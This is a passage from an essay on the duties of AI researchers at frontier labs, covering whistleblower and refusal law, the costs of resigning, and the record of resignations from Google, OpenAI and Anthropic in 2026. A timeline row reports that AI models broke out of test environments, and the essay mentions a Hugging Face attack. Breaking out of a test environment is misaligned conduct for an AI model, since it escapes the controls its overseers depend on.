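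Whatever OpenAI's real reason was, its remaining researchers have to decide what they can safely discuss. The three wrote in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal a week earlier. This makes steps short of resigning riskier. If Tomas thinks an email to an outside evaluator might get him fired, he may say nothing, even though he would resign over a serious enough danger.

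### What happens to people who report

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them. Of the employees whose names were public, 82% said that, as a result, the company had dismissed them, pressured them to quit or significantly changed their duties. Many also reported moving to another industry or town to escape harassment.

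The figure is based on whistleblowers' allegations, and it leaves out people whose employers quietly resolved their concerns and those who stayed silent for fear of retaliation. The employees in the study were reporting fraud by large companies, so they could usually point to a broken law, whereas an AI researcher may be warning about something lawful. However, the best AI researchers can probably find new work more easily than most of those employees could.

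Money affected whether people reported fraud. US law lets someone who exposes fraud against the government share in what the government recovers, and such frauds are common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill now before Congress, would not directly offer such a reward, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

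Anonymity may not protect a whistleblower for long. In July 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Meta about an allegation that it had dismissed two anonymous whistleblowers after they cooperated with the Senate, according to his office's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026). Astral Codex Ten warns that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document. It also describes complaining internally and then reporting the same problem anonymously as a classic mistake, because the company can guess who made the report.

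That warning is a problem for any duty modelled on older professions such as auditing and law, which usually require people to raise a concern internally before going outside the company. If Ingrid did that, she would be the obvious suspect once the concern got out. A duty to raise concerns internally first would therefore be much fairer if the law protected people who did so.

### Which warnings does the law protect?

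Most US employees work "at will", meaning their employer may dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Several laws limit this power, but they protect employees who give warnings better than those who refuse work.

| Law or rule | Protects warnings about | Protects refusal of | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Suspected breaches of law | Tasks that would break the law | In force |
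| California SB 53 | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the Act | Nothing | In force since January 2026 |
| US workplace safety law | Hazards to workers | Tasks that put the worker in urgent danger of death or serious injury | In force |
| *Pierce v. Ortho* (New Jersey) | Not at issue | Tasks that violate a clear public policy | Still a precedent in New Jersey |
| EU whistleblower directive | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Nothing | Applies to the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
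| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Breaches of federal law and substantial, specific dangers | Apparently nothing | A bill; still pending on 5 November 2026 |

Section 1102.5 covers employees in California generally, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based there. Ingrid needs only reasonable cause to believe that her company is breaking a law or regulation. She can report this to a government agency, or to someone in the company who has authority over her or can investigate the problem. The section should therefore protect her if the two checks are in the company's published SB 53 framework. If they aren't, she needs to find another law that the run would break.

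If the company then dismisses her and she sues, she must show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This requirement helps employees whose employers give an unrelated reason. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

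The section does not list the public, newspapers or private evaluators such as METR among those to whom an employee can safely report, so it gives little protection to a researcher who resigns publicly. The company can no longer dismiss her, but it can sue her if she reveals confidential information. Federal trade secrets law does allow her to give such information in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law.

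SB 53 goes further by protecting warnings about some dangers that are not illegal. An employee can report a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. She can report it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with power to act. But the Act protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Tomas qualifies, while Ingrid may not because she is a capability researcher, even though she is the one ordered to start the run.

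Sayidali and colleagues also think SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk too high. They prefer the federal bill Grassley introduced in May 2025, which would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Courts have applied that standard to federal employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. The bill would also cover contractors and former employees, and Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, The Legal 500 reports. Congress has not passed it, so researchers cannot yet rely on it.

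Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a rival draft House bill that would create whistleblower protections but also override state laws on model development for three years. Whether the bill would affect the protections in SB 53 depends on its final wording.

Some conduct that seems merely dangerous may also be illegal. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* claims that the company broke existing state law by testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If the courts agree, more warnings about unsafe testing will count as reports of illegal conduct. Even before they decide, the lawsuit may help a researcher show that she had reasonable cause to think a similar test was illegal.

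In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, Devin Kim claims that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts. He alleges that his supervisor dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give a presentation on safety, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*. Neither xAI nor its owner SpaceX had commented when the article appeared. Kim is trying to bring a complaint about danger under a law that covers legal breaches, by presenting it as a prediction of illegal conduct.

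The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. An employee is protected if she has reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true, and she may go to an authority without telling her employer. If the employer punishes her afterwards, it must prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects people who go public, but normally only if an earlier report to an authority produced no adequate action, or if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. It could help a researcher in Paris, but it is much less clear what it could do for one in San Francisco whose employment contract falls under Californian law.

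Anthropic's stock-market listing gave its employees another protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is fraud on shareholders. Someone in Helen's position at a listed company could use this protection if the company misled investors about its safety checks, but not if it told them it had skipped some.

### Does the law protect a refusal?

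Suppose Ingrid tells nobody outside the company and simply declines to start the run. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, but in *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeal court held that the activity must actually be illegal. A reasonable but mistaken belief that the run is illegal would therefore protect Ingrid if she reported it, but if she refuses to start it, she may lose her job and her case.

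The best-known American judgment on refusing research is *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980). Grace Pierce, a doctor, was helping Ortho develop a liquid diarrhoea medicine for infants and elderly people. The formula had 44 times the concentration of saccharin that regulators allowed in diet drinks, and scientists disagreed about whether saccharin caused cancer. Pierce refused to continue, citing the Hippocratic oath, and Ortho took her off the project. She regarded this as a demotion, resigned and sued.

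The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that an employer may not fire someone for refusing to violate a clear mandate of public policy. It added that a professional code of ethics can sometimes express such a policy, and that professionals have a special duty to follow their codes as well as the law. A code that serves only the profession's own interests would probably not count.

Pierce lost anyway. The court found nothing in the oath that clearly forbade the research, since Ortho could not test the drug on people without approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. It treated the case as a disagreement between doctors and feared chaos if one researcher could stop a project because of personal conscience.

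Ingrid could reply that no regulator has to approve her run, so the safeguard that reassured the court is missing. She also relies on two named checks, which are more specific than a general fear of the product. But she would still need a code that clearly forbids the run, and the ACM's general duty to avoid harm probably would not be enough. California's courts are stricter, because they require the public policy to come from a constitution, a statute or a regulation. A professional code could not protect her there unless the law had adopted its rules.

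New Jersey later expanded employees' protection with its Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986, which covers those who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is illegal or incompatible with a clear public policy on health, safety or the environment.

US workplace safety law gives workers a right to refuse dangerous tasks, but a researcher could rarely use it. Under the federal rule, a worker must reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no reasonable alternative. The danger must also be too urgent to wait for inspectors, and if possible the worker must first have asked the employer to remove it. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), a case about two maintenance workers who refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor less than two weeks after a colleague had fallen through it and died.

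The rule covers workplace hazards that threaten the worker. Ingrid will be sitting safely at a desk on Friday, and the people in danger may be thousands of miles away. If the model eventually threatened everyone, it would threaten her too, but as a member of the public.

British law can protect employees who refuse work because it would endanger people outside the workplace. It covers employees who take appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from a danger they reasonably believe is serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal decided that "other persons" could include the public. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London could try this argument, though she would need to show that she reasonably believed the danger was imminent.

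### Does a high cost cancel the duty?

Suppose a haulage firm orders a driver to take a lorry with faulty brakes through a crowded town. He must refuse, even if the firm will dismiss him, because he may not endanger other people to keep his wages. If the firm then sends another driver, the first driver should warn someone, but few people would think he had to resign in protest. People usually have to accept heavier losses to avoid doing serious harm themselves than to stop somebody else from doing it.

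On this reasoning, personal loss is a weak excuse for starting a reckless training run and a stronger one for failing to resign. If Ingrid's ordinary work is itself reckless, she will find it harder to avoid resigning, because she would have to refuse nearly everything her manager gave her. A threat of dismissal may make her less blameworthy for giving in, as Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity allows, but the run would be just as dangerous.

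Older professions make a similar distinction. The engineers in Case 65-12 were justified in refusing work they thought unsafe, even though they would probably lose their jobs. But the SEC rejected requiring in-house lawyers to resign as too harsh.

Morality can demand a greater sacrifice when the possible harm is human extinction, but not an unlimited one. A critic could answer that the limits above are still too generous. If Ingrid's work adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, and $3 million in lost shares looks trivial. Someone who sincerely accepts such an estimate should be willing to lose a great deal. But nobody can measure a probability that small, and the same calculation could require almost any sacrifice from anyone who might slightly change the risk, including the canteen cook.

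### One client or a whole livelihood

Meeting their duty usually costs auditors much less. Suppose the paint manufacturer pays 1% of the fees at Marta's firm. If the firm drops the manufacturer, it loses 1% of its income until it finds another client, and Marta keeps her salary. Ingrid would lose all of hers. Some auditors have more to lose, such as a partner whose career depends on one large client.

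Accountants have tried to limit this dependence in advance. Under their international code, a firm must take precautions if one listed company or other public interest client provides more than 15% of its fees for two years in a row. If this continues for five years, the firm must normally stop auditing that client. An auditor who can survive without a client can more easily stand up to it. An AI researcher, by contrast, may depend on one company for her salary, most of her savings and her visa.

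It would be unfair, then, to turn the auditor's duty to withdraw into a duty for employees to resign. A company could help its researchers lose less money when they withdraw from a project by promising them other work and letting their shares continue to vest.

If cost cancelled the duty entirely, a company could free its staff from it by making it more expensive to leave. For example, it could hold back most of their shares until the fourth year, and the more it promised them, the better their excuse for staying would be. Researchers who sign such a contract knowing that the work may become reckless are partly responsible for how much they would lose by leaving. They could ask for more salary and fewer deferred shares, or save enough to live on for a year.

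### Does wealth weaken the excuse?

A researcher who already owns $5 million in shares and would lose another $5 million by resigning can still support herself. She would give up a more comfortable future, which is a real loss, but it is hard to see why avoiding that loss should entitle her to contribute to serious harm. The excuse is even weaker if she earned the first $5 million by doing the work she now considers wrong.

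However, researchers cannot always turn their shares into cash. Shares in a private company may be difficult to sell, and employees usually have to wait some months after a stock-market listing to sell theirs. New recruits may have no vested shares. A rich researcher may also depend on a visa or have a partner who cannot move.

If wealth makes a difference, two people who do the same work may have different obligations. Ordinary morality already accepts this, since rich people should generally give more to charity, but a professional duty that varied with wealth would be hard to enforce because no disciplinary board could easily examine every member's savings. The profession could require acts whose financial risk even its poorest members can bear, such as objecting and refusing to falsify a test, and leave resignation to each person's conscience. Wealthy researchers might then have a moral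 duty to leave but not a professional one.

Some researchers have promised their shares to charity. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a programme in which the company matches their pledges, according to Qazinform's *Anthropic pledges shares for public good*. Suppose Tomas has pledged $2 million in unvested shares through a similar scheme at his company, which matches gifts one for one. If he resigns, charities lose $4 million, but he loses nothing he meant to keep, so he cannot claim that resigning would demand too great a personal sacrifice. He can only argue that the donations would do enough good to outweigh the harm the company might cause with his help.

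## What have refusals and resignations by AI researchers achieved?

The attention that refusals and resignations attract is easy to document, because journalists report who resigned and websites count views. It is much harder to show that a company changed its conduct because somebody refused a task or left, since companies also respond to accidents, customers, investors and competitors.

### Google and Project Maven

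In 2018, Google's staff won one of the clearest concessions, and most of them kept their jobs. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google should not be in the business of war. They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy against building "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned. Separately, nine engineers refused to build a security feature that would have helped Google win secret military work, and managers postponed the feature.

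In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon when it expired in March 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Staff pressure probably caused much of this, because Google did nearly everything an employee letter had asked for within months of receiving it. But academics were also campaigning against the project, and the contract was small for a company of Google's size, so Google gave up little revenue.

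Google staff got the company out of Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. Google kept some military work, and in February 2025 it dropped from its principles the pledge on weapons that staff had won almost seven years earlier.

OpenAI's staff had less success with a similar complaint. According to The Decoder, when some of them raised concerns about the company's Pentagon contracts, Sam Altman told them that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that."

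### Hinton in 2023 and OpenAI in 2024

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced in May 2023, at 75, that he had left Google after a decade there. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected the company. He was not protesting against Google, which he said had acted very responsibly, so he had no demand for it to meet.

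News organisations around the world covered Geoffrey Hinton's warning about AI when he left Google in May 2023. Later that month, he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. However, AI was already in the news before he left, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March and thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Google went on building more powerful models after his departure. Hinton was one of the most famous scientists in the field, so a little-known researcher should not expect the same audience.

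When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as NDTV's *We Are Summoning An Alien Species* recounts. He had first raised his concerns internally, and said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time. He did not urge colleagues to leave too. In his parting message, quoted in Fortune (2024), he told them he believed they could "ship" the cultural change that was needed.

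Altman conceded publicly that OpenAI had more to do. Less than two weeks after Leike explained his departure, the company set up a board committee on safety and security. That September it made the committee independent of Altman and gave it the power to delay a release. The resignations may have sped up these changes. But OpenAI had also just begun training its next major model when it formed the committee, and its governance had been under scrutiny since the board dismissed and reinstated Altman in November 2023.

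The departures also left fewer people to press for the change Leike wanted. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained. He described those who left as "individually giving up" rather than acting together. This fits Hirschman's worry that exit can weaken voice, although many of them may have left because of the company's shift towards products, whatever Leike did.

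Kokotajlo had tried to change OpenAI from inside. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) relays in Chinese a New York Magazine article published on 5 October 2026, in which he recalled that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone and expressing agreement, but then did nothing. His refusal to sign the exit agreement had a more definite result, because OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. Journalists could publish the exact wording, and OpenAI could delete it without delaying any models.

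### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. NDTV attributes his departure to pressure to set safety work aside for rapid deployment, which is a more specific complaint than those in the passages other outlets quoted.

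He made no specific complaint, so it is hard to know what Anthropic could have done to satisfy him. About two weeks later, despite his warning, the company dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. It had probably been working on the new policy since before he resigned, so the change was not necessarily a response to him.

In the same week, the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Barrett, writing for Scripps News, reports that Hitzig argued users had given the chatbot an unprecedented "archive of human candor", including their medical fears and relationship problems. Hitzig argued that a company that made money by advertising to these users would have an incentive to influence their behaviour in ways that nobody yet knew how to detect or prevent. OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News.

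Hitzig objected to a business decision, so outsiders can at least check whether ChatGPT carries advertising and what rules govern it. There is little evidence that her departure changed OpenAI's plans. CNN (2026) presented her and Sharma as part of a wave of people "loudly ringing the alarm bell" as they left. The coverage made both warnings more prominent, but a reader could easily have missed that Hitzig's was about advertising while Sharma's was much broader.

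### Coxon and September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew much more attention. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, though the audience may have been smaller because X counts repeat views by the same person. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so critics could not easily accuse him of promoting the company's stock.

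Coxon argued that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they felt they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. According to Huxiu, he decided to leave after talking to Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the next year. He said some of those involved no longer expected government regulation or international cooperation to arrive in time. The conversation shows that he knew what management intended, but not that he asked them to change course before leaving. In The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a reprinted New York Times report, he described his decision as mostly a gradual emotional process until "it kind of snapped".

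In his thread, he asked other researchers to consider calling for "different conditions"; Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the thread in full. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also believed no company could responsibly build AI more capable than humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

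Some people in the industry were already expressing similar doubts. Hours earlier, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had written that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). The companies had also paused some work over the summer.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
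| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke out of test environments; both pause some evaluations | Huamani |
| End of July | More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies ask for tools to slow automated AI development | Nolan |
| August | OpenAI halts training of its latest models for two weeks, then resumes under tighter controls | The Straits Times |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns; Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agrees that AI could kill everyone | The Straits Times |
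| 9 September | Anthropic and OpenAI publish statements about safety and slowing down | The Straits Times |
| 11 September | Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind says he fears AI will kill everyone; Representative Ro Khanna calls for an AI regulator | The Straits Times |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower progress; Altman and Elon Musk quickly agree | The Straits Times |
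| 29 September | Six companies promise President Trump that they will "self-police" AI development | Tom's Hardware |

The summer pauses cannot have been a response to Coxon's resignation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were very likely not responding to it either when they introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the United States had a federal regulator. The Straits Times mentioned the bill the day after he resigned, so work on it had almost certainly started earlier.

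His influence on what other researchers said is much better documented. Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks were responding directly to him. One Anthropic employee wrote in the company's chat that "Jacob took the group chat public", and called this a good thing. Six people told The New York Times that some AI workers were now urging senior executives to pause development. Employees who had kept their fears to themselves could see that a colleague had spoken and that others agreed with him.

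Coxon's influence on the executives is less clear. Amodei published his essay four days after the resignation, which may have affected its timing. But Amodei had already called for regulation in 2025, and The Straits Times lists him among the people who asked Washington in July to support a coordinated slowdown. The executives may also have had commercial motives, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to reassure investors after a summer of break-ins.

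In its statement of 9 September, Anthropic said it regularly tested its models for dangerous capabilities and published its research. It wanted a "lawful, verifiable way" for the industry to pace releases. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not properly safeguard. Altman told staff around this time that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its competitors. Google DeepMind declined to comment. The statements from Anthropic and OpenAI left both companies free to continue, either because competitors had not agreed to slow down or because they judged their own safeguards adequate. Nolan reported that both were said to be working on more powerful models.

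By late November, according to Shaya Zarkesh, a former employee, Anthropic had taken the more demanding steps of placing outside evaluators inside the company, delaying its next major pretraining run and moving many capability researchers to safety work. These measures are better evidence of changed conduct than any statement. Coxon's resignation may have contributed to them, but the summer's accidents, the staff's July letter, Amodei's own views or a wish to set an example for competitors might have led to the same measures without it.

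### Was Coxon too vague?

Two days after the resignation, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had given regulators nothing to act on, because he had not identified a dangerous project, released an email showing that managers had ignored a warning or named anyone who should step down. The journalist Ian Krietzberg similarly observed that Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he had revealed no private information about either company.

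Forlini also wrote that he had suggested no new legislation. That is a little unfair, since he had raised the possibility of a temporary ban. But he had not explained who would impose it, which models it would cover or how anyone would check that companies complied. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

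The earlier cases give Forlini's criticism some support. Google's staff objected to one contract with an expiry date, and the dispute over OpenAI's exit terms concerned a document that anyone could read. But in both cases a single company could do what its critics wanted, and the concessions were easy to make. Coxon wanted an entire industry to slow down, which would be much harder to achieve even if he had published a detailed plan, and publishing more internal evidence might have exposed him to a lawsuit. Forlini thought Coxon's lack of detail had one possible advantage, because other researchers might now feel able to voice their unease without first proving a case.

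### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

David Robinson explained his resignation from OpenAI in The Atlantic on 3 October. In three and a half years there, he had led the creation of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for twelve releases, according to Huxiu. He objected to the constant rush from one release to the next, and wanted frontier AI companies to run more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

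Tom's Hardware reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in the company's thinking, but found this next to impossible because everything moved so fast. According to Huxiu, he and his colleagues had little time even to consider such a change. If so, he lacked time as well as influence, and even a manager who welcomed his ideas might not have freed him from the next safety report.

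Robinson recommended that AI companies learn from safety experts in fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, which OpenAI could do without waiting for its competitors. Joshua Achiam gave the clearest sign of agreement, accepting the core of Robinson's criticism while still working at OpenAI. But OpenAI had already promised in August, before Robinson's essay appeared, to set clearer rules on stopping dangerous runs. If it tightened its procedures further, that would not by itself show that Robinson was the cause.

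### A quiet exit explained three months later

Zarkesh left Anthropic around the end of August, shortly before Coxon, but did not explain why publicly until *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), dated 26 November and updated on 1 December. He writes that he joined in October 2024 to research how models learn to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

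Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's leaders sincerely want to do good, and that this is part of the problem. If they think their company is the most likely to act well, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can justify weakening a safety policy that would slow it down. He says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

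He also thinks staff have an incentive to distrust competitors, because the better they think of OpenAI, the harder it is to justify racing against it. Jeff Wu, who worked at both companies, similarly recalls in the New York Magazine interviews that Anthropic needed a story in which its competitors were evil, while OpenAI played down the most extreme risks. As former employees, the two may share a bias, but neither had to flatter Anthropic to keep a job there.

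Waiting three months seems to have improved Zarkesh's argument. In that time he had hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, safety researchers and journalists, and he says he did not recognise the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left. But the delay also meant that his former colleagues went through the arguments of September without hearing from him.

Zarkesh's request is more practical than a general appeal for caution. He wants Anthropic to question its distrust of competitors, and he calls OpenAI's recent publication of its models' perplexity losses an "olive branch". These losses measure how well a model predicts text, and companies normally keep them secret because they help to show how fast the companies are improving. Zarkesh admits that the measure is only a rough guide to danger and that OpenAI may favour it for competitive reasons. At the start of December,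 it was too early to know whether his letter had persuaded anyone.

### The people who never explain

William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 and at first declined to say why. He later spoke publicly about his concerns and testified to the US Senate. Other researchers never speak publicly about why they left. A quiet resignation may still slow a project or persuade a colleague, but outsiders can't measure these effects if nobody reports them. Alberto argues in *The Singularity Paradox* that the press covers researchers who move to a competitor and largely ignores those who leave the industry for good. The famous cases may therefore be a poor guide to why researchers usually leave and what their leaving usually achieves.

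In 2019 the British think tank Doteveryone reported on a survey of about 1,000 technology workers in the United Kingdom. It found that 28% had seen decisions about a technology that they thought could harm people or society, and 18% of that group had left their company as a result, or about 5 in every 100 workers surveyed. Among those who worked on AI, 59% had seen such decisions and 27% of that group had left, or about 16 in every 100.

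The survey predates ChatGPT and covered many kinds of harm, so it can't show how many people have left frontier AI companies over catastrophic risk. It also relied on respondents' own judgments of what was harmful and their own accounts of why they had left. But even in the AI group, nearly three-quarters of those who had seen a potentially harmful decision did not leave because of it. Some may have stayed and changed the decision, and others may have needed the salary.

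### What people build after leaving

Some people have more influence in their next job than they had by resigning. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, founded AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI companies. He told New York Magazine that companies should not assess their own work. If governments or investors start to require these audits, his work there could matter more than the publicity around his departure.

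The departure with the largest known effect may be that of Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. Barrett reports that they cited concerns about governance. Their company gave safety researchers who no longer trusted OpenAI, including Leike, another place to work. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting valuable precedents for transparency and publishing useful alignment research, but he also believes it significantly accelerated the AI race by advancing the most capable models and putting more pressure on OpenAI and Google.

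## Can staff do more by staying, alone or together?

Many researchers who think the work is dangerous stay at frontier AI companies, and some outsiders who share that fear have taken jobs there. In autumn 2026, people who largely agreed about the danger gave these researchers opposite advice.

### Bengio's case for leaving

Yoshua Bengio addressed his letter of 8 October to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He began by admitting that for a long time he wrongly played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he assumed that others would fix any catastrophic risk in time. He changed course after ChatGPT appeared. He now asks researchers to consider honestly whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink.

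He does not condemn those who stay, and he grants that they have far more information and resources for bringing about change than the public does. But he thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough. He rejects the argument that the United States must reach recursive self-improvement before China, and each American company's claim that it must get there first. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time, even though the companies ask them to.

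This argument for leaving is stronger in Ingrid's case than in Tomas's. She makes models more powerful, so she speeds up the race by staying. Tomas may have failed to make his company safe, but that does not show that the company would be safer without him.

Bengio also has an interest in the answer, because he is recruiting. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to put safety ahead of commercial imperatives, as he explained in *Introducing LawZero*. He writes in his letter that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, and that LawZero and organisations like it lack "time, and people like you". He founded LawZero because of the beliefs he now urges on others, so his interest doesn't make him wrong, and he can offer researchers somewhere to go. Critics doubt that LawZero can develop its safer kind of AI soon enough to matter, given how much the AI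 companies spend.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for another outside organisation, the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. Someone in Tomas's position might likewise keep doing safety work after leaving, but with less access to unreleased models.

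### Carlsmith's case for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), by contrast, explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was leaving a large grant-making organisation to join Anthropic, where he would help write the principles that shape the character of its AI model, Claude.

Carlsmith joined even though he did not think the work was safe. He puts the chance that this technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try.

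However, he thought his background suited him to this job, and he wanted to see firsthand how a company makes the kind of decisions he had written about. He judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a frontier company can do things that outsiders cannot, such as share credible evidence of danger. He was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He was also wary of counting on Anthropic to act well when doing so would seriously hurt its business.

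Carlsmith thinks a person can do good even at a company that does harm overall. But he accepts that, by default, people strengthen whatever their organisation is doing, so someone at a harmful company should expect to do harm unless their work works against that harm. Tomas could plausibly claim that his does, but Ingrid would find that claim much harder to make.

He also worried that Anthropic employs too many of the people who care about safety, that colleagues and money might distort his views, and that outsiders might take his presence as an endorsement. He agreed in advance that he would need Anthropic's approval only for writing about his own work there. If he could not do roughly the public writing he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He would also leave if he concluded that joining had been a mistake, though he thought he was more likely to go because he could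 do better work elsewhere.

One reader commented that the essay reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Another, in the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, asked why Carlsmith would accept shares when his own work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or let the shares lose value, but that some risk remained. A company could remove much of this conflict of interest by paying such staff in cash.

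### Pressure from both sides

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours does not think everyone should make the same choice. After OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers in October, he called for more staff to object loudly inside the companies and sometimes to quit and speak out. He also called for more journalists, experts and campaigners to press the companies from outside.

One of Wiblin's examples is a draft federal law that Anthropic had privately promoted. He says that only the Commerce Secretary could have asked for a model's training to be halted, and would have had to prove to a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent. The order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden most of the leading state laws on AI. After it leaked, critics attacked it online. Anthropic's chief executive conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic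 promised to rewrite the part on state laws. Wiblin thought the promised changes were too small and urged Anthropic's staff to keep objecting. He also complained that Anthropic's secrecy had made it hard to object earlier, so the staff's influence depended partly on the leak.

Wiblin thinks companies listen because they fear that staff will see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. If so, researchers who leave give those who stay more leverage.

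OpenAI's staff seem to have used some of this leverage. Curi reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff also say they helped persuade the company to work with state lawmakers, and it later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI said it ultimately bases its positions on what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash.

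None of these concessions made OpenAI train models more slowly. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, thinks staff can influence whether their employers sign a military contract. But he does not expect them to turn the companies away from their main aim, which he takes to be automating human work, starting with AI research.

### Letters, unions and a right to refuse

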